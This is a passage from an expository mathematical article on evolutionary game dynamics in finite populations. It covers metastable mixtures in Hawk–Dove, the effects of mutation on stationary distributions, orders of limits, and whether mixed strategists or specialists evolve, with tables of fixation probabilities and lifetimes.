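Under weak selection, the logarithm of a mixture's lifetime grows as Nw times the depth of the valley in V, measured from the lower of the peaks on either side. The condition for an essentially metastable state compares only the heights of those two peaks, so it does not determine how long the mixture lasts.

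In the game with x* = 1/4, the lower peak is the all-B end, at height 0, and the bottom of the valley is at −1/16. The lifetime therefore contains the factor e^(Nw/16). With w = N^(−2/3), this factor is about 2 in a population of 1,000, about 500 in a population of a million, and about 10^27 in a population of a billion. Over the same range, A's chance of taking over from the mixture falls from 1.5% to practically zero.

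At fixed payoffs, the fixation criterion puts Hawk–Dove in the same class as its variant with b = 2, since Dove almost always takes over large populations in both games. Any reasonable criterion based on duration separates them, because only the original has a long-lived mixture.

Chalub and Souza's own earlier paper, *Fixation in large populations*, describes a metastable phase in coexistence games whose length increases exponentially with N.

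### Is the long-lived mixture dynamically relevant?

In the revised version of their paper, Chalub and Souza answer that a quasi-stationary distribution can exist without mattering for the dynamics, because a population may be absorbed before it settles into that distribution. To persist for an exponentially long time, a population generally must have a very low absorption rate and settle fast enough. They suggest that this combination does not seem to occur outside essentially metastable states.

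The first part of this reply is correct. Hawk–Dove with b = 2 has a quasi-stationary distribution that almost no population ever reaches. The second part is wrong for two-player coexistence games, as their own scaling shows.

Diaconis and Miclo (2014), in *On quantitative convergence to quasi-stationarity*, confirm the settling rate used earlier, ρ_2 − ρ_1, for reversible processes such as the Moran process. For the game with x* = 1/4 and w = N^(−2/3), the diffusion approximation gives these typical times:

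| N | Generations to settle | Generations to lose a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 27,000 | 12 million |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.7 million | about 10^33 |

The population settles several hundred times faster than it is absorbed in the first case, and about 10^26 times faster in the second. The mixture is therefore dynamically relevant even though it is not essentially metastable. Assaf and Mobilia also find that the population settles before it is absorbed when the strength of selection is fixed.

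Chalub and Souza support their suggestion with a calculation for N = 100, which shows that absorption is slowest when x* is close to 1/2. The valley picture predicts this, since for a given γ the barrier is highest when x* is in the middle. But a calculation at one population size can't show how lifetimes grow with N, and they plot only the absorption rate, not the settling rate.

Their earlier simulations, in *Fitness potentials and qualitative properties of the Wright-Fisher dynamics* (Chalub and Souza, 2018), have a similar limitation. Populations of 100 with x* = 0.7 typically lost a type. At the strength of selection used, the exponential factor in the lifetime is only e^4.5, or about 90, compared with about 270,000 for x* = 1/2. If Nw were five times larger, the factor for x* = 0.7 would be about six billion.

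The theorem remains a valid result about final outcomes. It identifies the mixtures that someone could detect in a very large population by recording only the starting shares and the eventual winners. But "metastable" usually refers to how long a state lasts, and a mixture can last for an extremely long time without being essentially metastable in the theorem's sense.

### How fast selection weakens

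Hawk–Dove has x* = 1/2, so it meets the condition, yet at fixed payoffs Dove almost always wins in a large population. Both results are correct, because the theorem assumes that selection weakens as the population grows. Hawk–Dove is symmetric in the fitness differences used by the integral formula, but not in the fitness ratios used by the exact formula.

For small w, adding up the logarithms of the exact ratios in Hawk–Dove gives

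ln(ρ_B/ρ_A) ≈ Nw²/3.

If w shrinks faster than 1/√N, this tends to zero, and the plateau stays at one half. If w shrinks more slowly, it grows without limit, and Dove's chance of winning tends to 1. The next table shows the effect in a population of a million:

| w | Value of w | Hawk's chance from the mixture | Exponential factor in the lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^(−2/3) | 0.0001 | 50% | e^25 |
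| N^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 42% | e^250 |
| N^(−2/5) | 0.004 | 0.5% | e^990 |
| 1 | 1 | practically 0 | e^80,000 |

Here the two criteria favour opposite conditions. Stronger selection makes the mixture last longer, but it also removes the plateau that would reveal it.

At fixed payoffs, the function that replaces V is the integral of ln(g/f) from 0 to x. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (2018) shows that, for large N and a fixed starting share of A, the places where this function is highest dominate the sums in the exact formula. In Hawk–Dove, the function is higher at the all-Hawk end than at the all-Dove end by 0.061, the value found earlier for I. In a population of 100, a lone Hawk has a 0.27% chance of taking over. This is its one-in-four chance of reaching the mixture multiplied by the roughly 1% chance of taking over from there.

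The condition for a lasting plateau at fixed payoffs is therefore I = 0, not x* = 1/2. The symmetric game with a = d = 1 and b = c = 2 satisfies both conditions, and its plateau is at 1/2.

Because *I* depends on ratios, adding the same amount to every payoff can change which strategy is likely to take over. *Fixation in large populations* gives a game with a stable mixture at 75% A in which A is almost certain to take over a large population. Subtracting ten from every payoff leaves the replicator equation unchanged, so the stable mixture is still 75% A, but A is now almost certain to disappear eventually.

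### A fragile condition

Even when selection weakens fast enough, the two peaks must have exactly the same height. If the equilibrium in a two-player game with γ = 1 and w = N^(−2/3) is at 0.49 instead of 0.50, A's chance of taking over from the mixture drops from 50% to 12% in a population of a million. In a population of a billion, it drops to about two in a billion. The mixture's lifetime changes much less. In a population of a million, its exponential factor is e^24 instead of e^25.

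Chalub and Souza acknowledge this sensitivity and found that it also affects computer arithmetic. In a four-player game that treats A and B symmetrically, each strategy must have a 50% chance of fixation when an even-sized population starts half and half. But when they programmed the exact formula in Python and Julia, A's computed fixation probability approached zero as N grew. Rounding errors had made one peak of the potential slightly higher than the other, and the formula's long sums and products magnified the difference. The integral approximation gave the correct value, one half.

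Real payoffs are never known this precisely, and there is usually no reason for the two peaks to be exactly equal. An essentially metastable state should therefore be rare unless a symmetry between the strategies makes the peaks equal, whereas a long-lived mixture requires only a deep enough valley.

Chalub and Souza also suggest a link to Lewontin's paradox, the observation that large populations have much less genetic diversity than neutral theory predicts. But a population's diversity depends on how long its variants last and how often new ones arise, and the fixation probability measures neither. Although plateaus tend to disappear as populations grow, larger populations keep both types for longer in coexistence games, so the loss of the plateau gives no reason to expect less diversity in them.

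## What mutation changes

Without mutation, a population that has lost its last Hawk stays all-Dove forever. If each offspring instead has a small probability u of using the strategy its parent does not use, all-Hawk and all-Dove are no longer absorbing, because a mutant appears in either of them after 1/u births on average. The population keeps moving among all its possible states, so we describe its long-run behavior by how much time it spends in each.

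### The stationary distribution

When i individuals play A, the next offspring is an A-player with probability

[(1 − u)i·f_i + u(N − i)g_i]/F,

where F is again the population's total fitness. The offspring replaces a random individual, as before. The population can now get from any state to any other, and a finite Markov chain with this property has exactly one *stationary distribution* π. This gives the long-run share of time in each state, whatever the starting point. Mutation has to go both ways, however. If Hawks could produce Doves but Doves could never produce Hawks, all-Dove would still be absorbing.

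The number of A-players changes by at most one at a time, so between any two moves from i to i + 1 there must be a move back. In the long run the two moves are therefore equally frequent:

π(i)P(i → i + 1) = π(i + 1)P(i + 1 → i).

Applying this repeatedly, starting from i = 0, gives

π(k) = π(0) × [P(0 → 1)/P(1 → 0)] × … × [P(k − 1 → k)/P(k → k − 1)],

and π(0) follows because the probabilities add up to 1. For a Hawk–Dove population of four with u = 0.01, the result is:

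| Hawks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time | 32.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 60.6% |

### Rare mutation

As u falls, a pure population waits longer for its next mutant, but the mutant's lineage still needs about the same time to take over or die out. The time spent in mixtures therefore shrinks to nothing, and the population effectively jumps between all-A and all-B. It jumps from all-B to all-A with probability uρ_A per step, and back with probability uρ_B. In the long run the jumps in each direction are equally frequent, so

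(time in all-A)/(time in all-B) = ρ_A/ρ_B.

Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, derive this ratio from the product formula and work out which strategy it favours in each type of two-strategy game. In Hawk–Dove, where a lone Dove becomes more likely to take over than a lone Hawk from N = 16, the shares are:

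| N | Share of time all-Hawk | Share of time all-Dove |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 10 | 58% | 42% |
| 15 | 51% | 49% |
| 16 | 49% | 51% |
| 50 | 11% | 89% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

One of their arguments, which they apply to a different type of game, also explains Dove's advantage in large populations. Averaged over all mixtures, Hawks and Doves both earn 2.5, but a Hawk's payoff varies between 1 and 4, and a Dove's only between 2 and 3. The ratio ρ_A/ρ_B depends on the average *logarithm* of each payoff, which is lower for Hawks because their payoff varies more around the same mean.

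The result is therefore specific to rules that depend on fitness ratios. Under the local comparison rule, with selection as strong as the rule allows, the steps on either side of the balance point nearly all cancel. The ratio ρ_A/ρ_B is about 4 in any population of four or more, so the population is all-Hawk about 80% of the time.

The ratio also holds only if mutation is equally common in both directions. Otherwise, it must be multiplied by the rate of mutation from B to A divided by the rate from A to B. In a population of 100, mutations from Dove to Hawk would have to be about 170 times as common as the reverse for the population to divide its time equally.

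Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, prove that for any number of strategies, the long-run shares are those of a Markov chain whose only states are the pure populations. Its jump probabilities are mutation rates multiplied by fixation probabilities. The population spends so little time in mixtures of three or more strategies that the game's behaviour there does not affect the long-run shares. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gives a second proof that covers a somewhat wider class of processes.

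One of Fudenberg and Imhof's examples has three strategies, each the best reply to itself:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 earns | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy 2 earns | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Strategy 3 earns | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

With equal mutation rates, a population of ten spends 72% of its time using strategy 1, 6% using strategy 2 and 22% using strategy 3, while a population of 50 spends 92% of its time using strategy 3. If players of strategy 2 mutate only a hundredth as often as the others, strategy 2's share rises from 6% to 87% in the population of ten. Its share is still only 0.4% in the population of 50, because fixation probabilities at that size differ by far more than a factor of 100.

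### How rare is rare enough

These results hold in the limit as u goes to zero. In *How small are small mutation rates?*, Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011) ask how small u must be for the limit to be a good approximation. They measure the error by the *total variation distance* between the true stationary distribution and the approximate one. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

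In their main analysis, an individual compares its payoff with that of a random other and copies the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)), where Δ is its own payoff minus the other's and β is the strength of selection. If the game is not a coexistence game, a mutation rate well below 1/(N ln N) is low enough. This agrees with the time a successful mutant needs to take over when one strategy dominates or both pure states are stable. The takeover needs N ln N steps, so at such a low rate the next mutation should usually arrive after it is complete. For a neutral population of 100, their bound guarantees an error below 1% if fewer than about 2.4 births in a million are mutations.

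In a coexistence game, the mixture must usually disappear before the next mutant arrives, and its lifetime grows exponentially with N. Wu and colleagues show that the mutation rate must then fall exponentially too. They write the condition as u < e^(−N)/√N, up to a constant. The exponent is only a scaling, and its coefficient depends on the payoffs and the updating rule. For the Moran process in Hawk–Dove, the rate must fall roughly as e^(−0.080N)/√N, with the same 0.080 that governs the mixture's lifetime. To be pure 99% of the time, a population can have at most about the following mutation rates:

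| N | Highest mutation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 4,400 births |
| 100 | 1 in 43 million births |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2 × 10^39 births |

The last rate is so low that the rare-mutation limit has no practical meaning for a Hawk–Dove population of 1,000. With one mutation per thousand births, the population stays near half Hawks almost all the time, typically within about 3.5 percentage points, whereas the rare-mutation formula predicts an all-Dove population.

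Under weak selection, however, Wu and colleagues note that a mutation rate below about 1/(N ln N) is small enough in every game, including coexistence games, if β shrinks as the population grows so that Nβ stays constant.

### Two limits, two answers

A simple game shows exactly how population size and mutation rate compete. Suppose each strategy earns 1 against the other and nothing against itself. Harper and Fryer (2013), in *Stationary Stability for Evolutionary Dynamics in Finite Populations*, give the full stationary distribution for this case, and adding up its two pure states gives

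share of time pure = 1/[1 + u(2^N − 2)].

With a mutation rate u of one per million births, a population of 10 is pure 99.9% of the time, a population of 20 about 49% of the time, and a population of 30 less than 0.1% of the time. The share of time a population is pure tends to 1 as u goes to zero at a fixed population size N, and to 0 as N goes to infinity at a fixed u.

The same competition occurs in Hawk–Dove. Let J(x) be the integral of ln(f/g) from 0 to x, where f and g are the average payoffs of Hawk and Dove. In a large population, the product formula makes a mixture with a share x of Hawks about u·e^(NJ(x)) times as likely as all-Dove, ignoring factors that change much more slowly. All-Hawk is about e^(NJ(1)) times as likely as all-Dove, with no factor u because leaving either pure state requires a mutation. J is 0 at all-Dove, 0.080 at half Hawks and −0.061 at all-Hawk.

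| Order | What decides the outcome | Long-run state |
|---|---|---|
| u → 0, then N → ∞ | The higher end of J | All Dove |
| N → ∞, then u → 0 | The highest point of J | Half Hawks |

In *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, Sandholm (2012) proves both results for a broad class of imitation rules and credits earlier work by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson for the finding that the two orders of limits conflict. These limits differ from the earlier limits in N and time because here time has already gone to infinity and mutation keeps every state reachable.

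Binmore and Samuelson favour the large-population limit in economics, where people often experiment or make mistakes. Sandholm adds that the rare-mutation limit may suit biology better, since genetic mutations can be very rare. This is reasonable when one strategy dominates or both pure states are stable, but not in coexistence games under strong selection. For the rare-mutation limit to apply there, mutation must be rare compared with the loss of the mixture. Even with one mutation per billion births, a Hawk–Dove population of more than about 200 is mixed most of the time.

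Sandholm also shows that a small change to the model removes the conflict. Suppose each strategy has at least one *committed agent* who always plays it. Others can then copy a strategy even if nobody else is using it, so the population can leave a near-pure state without a mutation. The chance of copying a single committed agent falls only in proportion to 1/N, which cannot offset the exponential growth of e^(NJ(x)). With a fixed number of committed agents, all orders of limits therefore give the same answer as the large-population limit. In Hawk–Dove, one committed Hawk and one committed Dove are enough to keep a very large population near half Hawks.

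### How long the population takes to settle

A stationary distribution describes a population only after enough time has passed for the starting state to have little effect. In *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012) measure this by the *mixing time*, the time until the distribution over states is within a chosen total variation distance of the stationary one. They use a distance of 1/4.

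They study populations of 100 with a mutation rate of 1/101, or about one mutation per generation. At this rate, without selection, all numbers of A-players are equally likely in the long run. They then strengthen selection in two symmetric games:

| a, b; c, d | Type | Fixation time without mutation | Mixing time with mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2; 2, 1 | Coexistence | Rises | Falls |
| 2, 1; 1, 2 | Both pure states stable | Falls | Rises |

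In the coexistence game, stronger selection moves the population towards the mixture faster from either side. With mutation, the population therefore settles sooner, because the stationary distribution is concentrated around the mixture. The same pull delays fixation when there is no mutation.

In the other game, selection pulls the population towards the nearer end, and the stationary distribution has a peak at each end. A population's starting point matters until it has had time to cross from one end to the other against selection. Black and colleagues calculate the crossing rate with the WKB method described earlier and find that the mixing time grows exponentially with N. Their formula agrees well with numerical solutions except in small populations.

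At much lower mutation rates, the supply of mutants can matter more than the strength of selection. In a Hawk–Dove population of 1,000 that starts as all Doves, with one mutation per million births, about 4,000 generations pass before a Hawk lineage becomes established. The population then gets close to the mixture in only a few dozen generations.

### Peaks of the stationary distribution

The stationary distribution shows where a population spends its time, so its peaks are natural candidates for stable states. Harper and Fryer use this idea to define stability for finite populations with mutation. They call a state a candidate *incentive stable state* if the population's expected composition after the next step is the same as its current one. For a mixture under the Moran process without mutation, this means that both strategies have the same fitness, which is also true at a mixed ESS.

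Harper and Fryer prove that in large enough populations, the local maxima and minima of the stationary distribution lie at such candidates, up to an error that vanishes as N grows. The error arises because at a peak, moves from i to i + 1 are as likely as moves from i + 1 back to i, whereas at a candidate, moves up from i are as likely as moves down from i. When N is large, i and i + 1 are almost the same share of the population, so the two conditions nearly coincide.

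They call the local maxima *stationary stable*. In one example with a = 1, b = 2, c = 3, d = 1 and N = 100, the ESS is a mixture with one third A-players, and with one mutation per thousand births the distribution peaks near 33 A-players. They also prove that in the two-strategy Moran process, at most one such maximum remains at a mixture if the mutation rate goes to zero as the population grows.

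A candidate need not be stable. When both pure states are stable, the mixed equilibrium x* is a candidate, but the stationary distribution has a minimum there. Frequent mutation can also create peaks that the game alone would not produce. If each strategy earns 1 against itself and 0 against the other, the replicator equation has no stable mixture. But Harper and Fryer find that with a mutation rate of 6/25, the stationary distribution for a large population has peaks at 40% and 60% A.

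This condition generalises the ordinary ESS and differs from ESS_N, which tests a pure population against a single mutant. In a Hawk–Dove population of 100, neither pure strategy is an ESS_N, but with one mutation per thousand births the stationary distribution has a broad peak at 51 Hawks. In a population of ten with the same mutation rate, the only peaks are at all-Dove and all-Hawk, and the population spends 96% of its time in those two states.

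A peak may account for little of the population's time. In the population of 100, all-Dove and all-Hawk are also peaks, because a pure population waits 1,000 births on average for a mutant, much longer than it stays with only one Hawk or one Dove. Yet the two pure states together account for only about 0.2% of the time. The probability near a peak is therefore a better guide than the peak's existence.

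### Stochastic stability in economics

Economists developed a similar theory to choose between equilibria in games that have several, such as a choice between two technical standards that each work well if everyone adopts them. A state is *stochastically stable* if its probability in the stationary distribution does not approach zero as the noise in people's choices vanishes, or as the population becomes large.

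In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, introduced the most influential models that treat mutations as rare mistakes. People usually choose a best reply to what others are doing, but they make a mistake with a small probability ε, regardless of how much payoff they lose by it. The population size stays fixed while ε goes to zero. Leaving an equilibrium then requires many mistakes close together, and the equilibrium that takes the most mistakes to leave is stochastically stable. In two-strategy games with two stable pure states, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

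In the Moran process with rare mutation, N also stays fixed as the mutation rate goes to zero, but the result can differ. Fudenberg and colleagues use the game a = 16, b = 8, c = 1, d = 24. Strategy B is risk-dominant, and everyone earns more when all play B than when all play A. In a population of 100, A becomes the better strategy once there are 52 A-players, while B needs only 49 B-players. If players make mistakes with probability ε, leaving all-A therefore takes three fewer mistakes than leaving all-B, so all-B is stochastically stable.

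Under the Moran process with rare mutation, the same population spends about nine million times as long in all-A as in all-B, again because A's payoff has the higher average logarithm. A's payoff varies between 8 and 16, while B's varies between 1 and 24, so B's higher average payoff doesn't make up for its low payoffs when rare.

The two kinds of model differ in what happens between mutations. In the economic models, a population near an equilibrium returns to it with certainty, and only further mistakes can move it away. In the Moran process, births and deaths are random, so a single mutant can take over without any more mutations. This explains why unequal mutation rates affect the long-run shares in the Moran process, whereas a constant ratio between mistake rates makes no difference in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model.

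The conflict between the two orders of limits in Hawk–Dove also depends on imitation. Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, studies two-strategy games in which players choose noisy best replies. In an all-Dove population, Hawk is the best reply, so a player who reconsiders will usually switch to it without making a mistake, even though nobody else plays it. Pure states in Hawk–Dove are therefore not traps, and Sandholm proves that with noisy best replies, both orders of limits select the same state in every two-strategy game.

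The type of noise can still affect which equilibrium is selected. In the models of Kandori, Mailath and Rob and of Young, all mistakes are equally likely. In the *logit* model, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff it loses, and in the *probit* model it falls exponentially with the square of that loss. Sandholm shows that these rules can select different equilibria when payoffs are nonlinear in the shares of the strategies. They all select the same equilibrium if one strategy is *stochastically dominant*, meaning that for any given payoff lead, it leads by at least that much over a larger range of mixtures than its rival does. When people meet at random to play a two-player game, payoffs are linear and this condition is equivalent to risk dominance, so these rules all select the same equilibrium.

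## A population of mixers against a mixture of specialists

Chance can eliminate Hawk play from a mixture of Hawks and Doves, but not from a population in which everyone plays Hawk half the time. The infinite-population model doesn't show which of these two populations is more likely to evolve.

### A tie in the infinite population

Suppose the population contains Hawks, Doves and mixers, who play Hawk with probability 1/2. Let h be the overall frequency of Hawk play. A Hawk earns 4 − 3h on average, a Dove 3 − h and a mixer 3.5 − 2h. At h = 1/2 all three earn 2.5.

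A population can have h = 1/2 with Hawks and Doves in equal numbers, with mixers alone, or with 20% Hawks, 20% Doves and 60% mixers. The replicator equation leaves these and all other combinations with h = 1/2 unchanged, so they form a line of rest points. Selection returns a population to this line but doesn't move it along the line.

Orzack and Hines (2005) call such predictions "degenerate" in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*. Another of their examples is the sex ratio in a population that mates at random. The theory predicts the population's overall proportion of sons, but not whether each parent produces both sexes or some specialise in sons and others in daughters.

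### How fluctuations help mixers

The tie holds only while h is exactly 1/2. The population's average payoff is 3 − 2h², so mixers earn more than the average by

(3.5 − 2h) − (3 − 2h²) = 2(h − 1/2)².

Mixers earn more than the average whether there is too much Hawk play or too little. At h = 0.6, for example, Doves earn 2.4, mixers 2.3 and Hawks 2.2. Hawks outnumber Doves, so the average is 2.28, slightly less than mixers earn.

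In a finite population, chance keeps changing the ratio of Hawks to Doves, and mixers gain whenever it departs from equilibrium in either direction. A population made up only of mixers has no Hawk-Dove ratio to change. The number of fights still varies from day to day, but this doesn't make any type more common, so the deviations don't accumulate.

In *The Effect of a Random Drift on Mixed and Pure Strategies*, Martins and Vicente (2007) make this argument for any two-player game with stable coexistence. They add noise to the replicator equation to represent environmental changes, and conclude that even an arbitrarily small amount lets mixers replace the specialists. In their simulation, the descendants of a single mixer replace them. The verbal argument is sound, but their stochastic equation includes only first-order effects of the noise, which leave the mixers' share unchanged. The mixers'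 gain is second-order, as the square in the formula above shows.

Their noise also affects only the specialists, but in a finite population chance changes the number of mixers too, and can eliminate them. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998) studied this case in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, using a finite Hawk–Dove model. According to Nunn and colleagues, mixers had an advantage in the simulations, but their probability of taking over did not approach 1 as the population grew.

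Nunn and colleagues explain this result by following the population along the line of rest points. One end of the line is all mixers and the other is half Hawks and half Doves. A large population stays close to the line and wanders along it until it reaches an end, which takes on the order of N generations. The mixers' advantage does not become decisive in large populations, for the following reasons:

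1. Random changes in the ratio of Hawks to Doves give h a variance proportional to 1/N. The mixers' average gain per generation is therefore also proportional to 1/N.
2. Random births and deaths change the mixers' own share, and the variance of that change per generation is proportional to 1/N as well.
3. Over N generations, both effects add up to an amount that doesn't depend on N. A larger population slows them down equally.

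If mixers start with a share m and the specialists are evenly divided, averaging over the fluctuations gives mixers a probability of taking over of

1 − (1 − m)².

| Mixers at the start | Mixers take over |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 19% |
| One third | 56% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 99% |

Nunn and colleagues' published formula gives slightly different values, such as 51% instead of 56% for a starting share of one third, but it doesn't depend on population size either.

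By the formula above, a single mixer among specialists is about twice as likely to take over as a neutral mutant. Specialists are much less likely to replace a large population of mixers, because Hawks and Doves would both have to become established and stay in balance while rare. Nunn and colleagues find that the probability of this is vanishingly small, so they expect mixers to predominate in the long run if these three types are the only ones possible.

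### Vickery's cheat and Maynard Smith's reply

Nunn and colleagues calculate payoffs from each strategy's share of the whole population, which in effect lets individuals play against themselves. If individuals don't play against themselves, a lone Hawk earns more than the half-and-half mixers around it. Vickery pointed out this kind of weakness in *How to cheat against a simple mixed strategy ESS* (1987), eight years after Riley's similar result.

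In a population of five, each individual plays the other four once. A Hawk earns 2.5 against a mixer and 1 against another Hawk. A mixer earns 2.5 against another mixer and 1.5 against a Hawk.

| Hawks | Mixers | Each Hawk's total | Each mixer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 5.5 | 6 |

A lone Dove can't cheat in the same way. It also earns 10, but each mixer earns 11, because mixers do well against Doves.

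Neill's formula for the break-even number of mutants gives three Hawks at every population size.

Maynard Smith replied in *Can a mixed strategy be stable in a finite population?* (1988). According to Taylor and colleagues, he concluded that a mixed ESS is more likely than a genetic polymorphism in a finite population. Vickery answered later that year in *Reply to Maynard Smith*.

Vickery's observation and Maynard Smith's conclusion are compatible, because a mutant that can invade need not be able to take over. In the Moran process, a lone Hawk takes over a population of five with probability 22%, slightly above the neutral 20%. In a population of ten, the probability is 8.5%, below the neutral 10%. Selection favours the Hawk's takeover in populations of up to seven and opposes it in larger ones, although the first Hawk always has the higher payoff.

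The residents can also remove the weakness by playing Hawk more often. Under Schaffer's finite-population ESS, they play Hawk with probability 5/6 when N = 5. Against four such residents, a lone Hawk earns a total of 6 and a lone Dove earns 8.67. In both cases, each resident earns the same total as the lone specialist.

### When the tests of invasion and takeover agree

For pure strategies, the two parts of the ESS_N definition can conflict, as they do for Tit-for-Tat among defectors. Wild and Taylor showed in *Fitness and evolutionary stability in game theoretic models of finite populations* (2004) that this conflict disappears in matrix games if individuals can use mixed strategies. Conditions based on reproductive fitness are then equivalent to conditions based on fixation probability.

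Hawk–Dove shows why small differences between strategies matter here. Recall that if the residents play Hawk with probability p and k mutants do so with probability m, the mutants' lead in total payoff is

(m − p)[N − 2p(N − 2)] − 2(k − 1)(m − p)².

Let p_N be the value of p that makes the bracket zero, which is Schaffer's stable probability for N above 4. There are two cases:

- If the residents play p_N, they are never the less fit type, so every mutant's chance of taking over is below 1/N.
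- If the residents play anything else, consider a mutant that is very slightly closer to p_N. The first term is positive and the squared term is too small to cancel it, whatever the number of mutants. The mutants are fitter at every stage, so their chance of taking over is above 1/N.

Both tests therefore identify p_N as the stable strategy. Tit-for-Tat can pass one test and fail the other because it differs so much from "always defect" that the squared term matters. In that game the squared term has the opposite sign and helps the mutants as they become common. A player who used Tit-for-Tat only very rarely would get too little help from the squared term to make up for doing worse at first.

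Wild and Taylor's result requires that individuals interact in pairs and that payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities. Molina and Earn's shared-good game meets neither requirement, so the two tests can give different results there, even for mutants very similar to the residents.

Wild and Taylor also assumed a particular updating rule, the Moran process. According to *On selection in finite populations*, Lessard's 2005 conditions for long-term stability, which are also based on fixation probabilities, cover both the Moran and Wright–Fisher processes. For small mutations in Hawk–Dove, the choice of rule makes little difference because the same type has the advantage at every stage of the replacement.

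Long-term stability concerns a succession of such replacements. If each mutant type takes over or dies out before the next one appears, small mutations tend to move the residents' Hawk probability towards p_N. However, a mutant on the other side of p_N from the residents can have an advantage when rare and a disadvantage when common. The two types may then coexist for an extremely long time, so the next mutant appears while both are still present, and the assumption of one replacement at a time fails.

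### How often the single mixed strategy evolves

Orzack and Hines asked how likely a finite population is to evolve to an ESS, meaning a uniform population, rather than to a polymorphism. They found that finite population size N has effects in both directions, of the same order in N, so neither becomes negligible relative to the other as the population grows.

In the running example, with a population of six Hawks, four Doves and one mixer, each Hawk and Dove earns 23.5 over ten encounters, but the mixer earns only 23. Individuals don't play against themselves, so a Hawk misses an encounter worth 1, a Dove one worth 3 and a mixer one worth 2.5. The specialists' missed encounters are worth 2 on average, so the mixer loses 0.5 more. In a population of N, the mixer therefore earns about 0.5/N less per encounter than the specialists.

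Fluctuations in the ratio of Hawks to Doves favour mixers. Under the Moran process the share of Hawks, h, has a variance of about 1.25/N, so the average of 2(h − 1/2)² is about 2.5/N. While mixers are rare, they therefore gain about five times as much from the fluctuations as they lose from self-exclusion. This factor of five is the same in populations of a thousand and a billion. Together, the two effects give a lone mixer a probability of about 1.9/N of taking over a large, balanced population of specialists, compared with 2/N if individuals could play against themselves.

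Both effects are strongest in small populations. Orzack and Hines emphasise this because Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright assumed only one qualitative relationship between population size and the intensity of selection. In models where a mutant's advantage is fixed, selection becomes more effective relative to chance as the population grows, but here the advantage shrinks as N increases.

The direction of the effects didn't settle the matter, so Orzack and Hines used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a probability by repeating a random process many times. They varied the population size, the type of competition between individuals, and the number and distribution of strategies at the start. The ESS generally evolved much less often than earlier work had reported, and the probability that it evolved depended on all of these conditions.

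The table shows that takeover probabilities can depend heavily on the starting population alone. A uniform population can therefore look almost inevitable in a simulation that starts with many mixers, but unlikely in a simulation of the same game that starts from a different population.

The outcome also depends on the number of strategies. If the initial population contains types on both sides of the equilibrium but none that plays it exactly, the population usually settles into a long-lived pair of types, one on each side, rather than becoming uniform.

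New mutations don't necessarily bring the population back to uniformity. Nunn and colleagues compare two situations:

- **All types play Hawk less than half the time.** Mutants closer to one half have an advantage over the residents, and its effect relative to chance grows with N. The residents' strategy typically stays within a distance of order 1/√N from one half.
- **A group of pure Hawks is also present.** The Hawks compensate for the other residents, so overall Hawk play is already at one half. Mutants closer to one half still have an advantage, but its effect relative to chance no longer grows with N. The other residents' strategy can wander much further from one half, even in a large population.

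In the second situation, individuals are no longer under direct pressure to mix because the population as a whole already has the right mixture. Only the weak advantage from fluctuations remains, so chance can produce a lasting division between individuals who often fight and those who usually back down.

These conclusions depend on the mutation rate. Nunn and colleagues assume that the average wait for a new mutant is much longer than N generations but much shorter than the exponentially long lifetime of a stable pair. Under this assumption, the population rarely contains more than three types at once, and one is lost before the next mutant appears.

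Changing conditions can favour mixers more consistently. Nunn and colleagues cite work by Dieckmann and Metz, who found that evolution ends in a uniform population using the equilibrium strategy if payoffs fluctuate or types differ in how often they interact. As in Martins and Vicente's model, environmental fluctuations don't have to shrink as the population grows.

### Which mixed strategies are most common under mutation

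If mutation can produce any mixed strategy, the population never settles permanently on one type. Tarnita, Antal and Nowak (2009), in *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with mixed strategies*, calculate how common each strategy is on average over the stationary distribution. They assume that:

- the population is large, but selection is so weak that its strength δ multiplied by N is small;
- an individual's fitness is 1 plus δ times its payoff;
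- with probability u, an offspring adopts a strategy drawn uniformly from all mixed strategies, regardless of its parent's strategy.

Without selection, all strategies would be equally common. Tarnita and colleagues say that selection favours a strategy if its abundance is above this level. When mutation is rare, at most two types are usually present at once, so a strategy's abundance depends on its average performance in pairwise contests with all the others. In the running example, selection favours a strategy that plays Hawk with probability p if

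−2p² + 2p − 1/3 > 0,

which means that p is between about 0.21 and 0.79. The expression is highest at p = 1/2, so the half-and-half strategy is the most common. Pure Hawk and pure Dove are both less common than average.

When mutation is frequent, all strategies are present in nearly equal amounts, so a strategy's abundance depends on how well it does against a uniform mixture. That mixture plays Hawk half the time. In the running example, all strategies earn the same against it, so the mutation rate doesn't change which strategies selection favours.

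In games with a different equilibrium, mutation can change which strategy is most common. Let p* be the equilibrium frequency of Hawk play and μ = Nu the expected number of mutations in N births. The most common strategy then plays Hawk with probability

p*(1 + μ/2) − μ/4,

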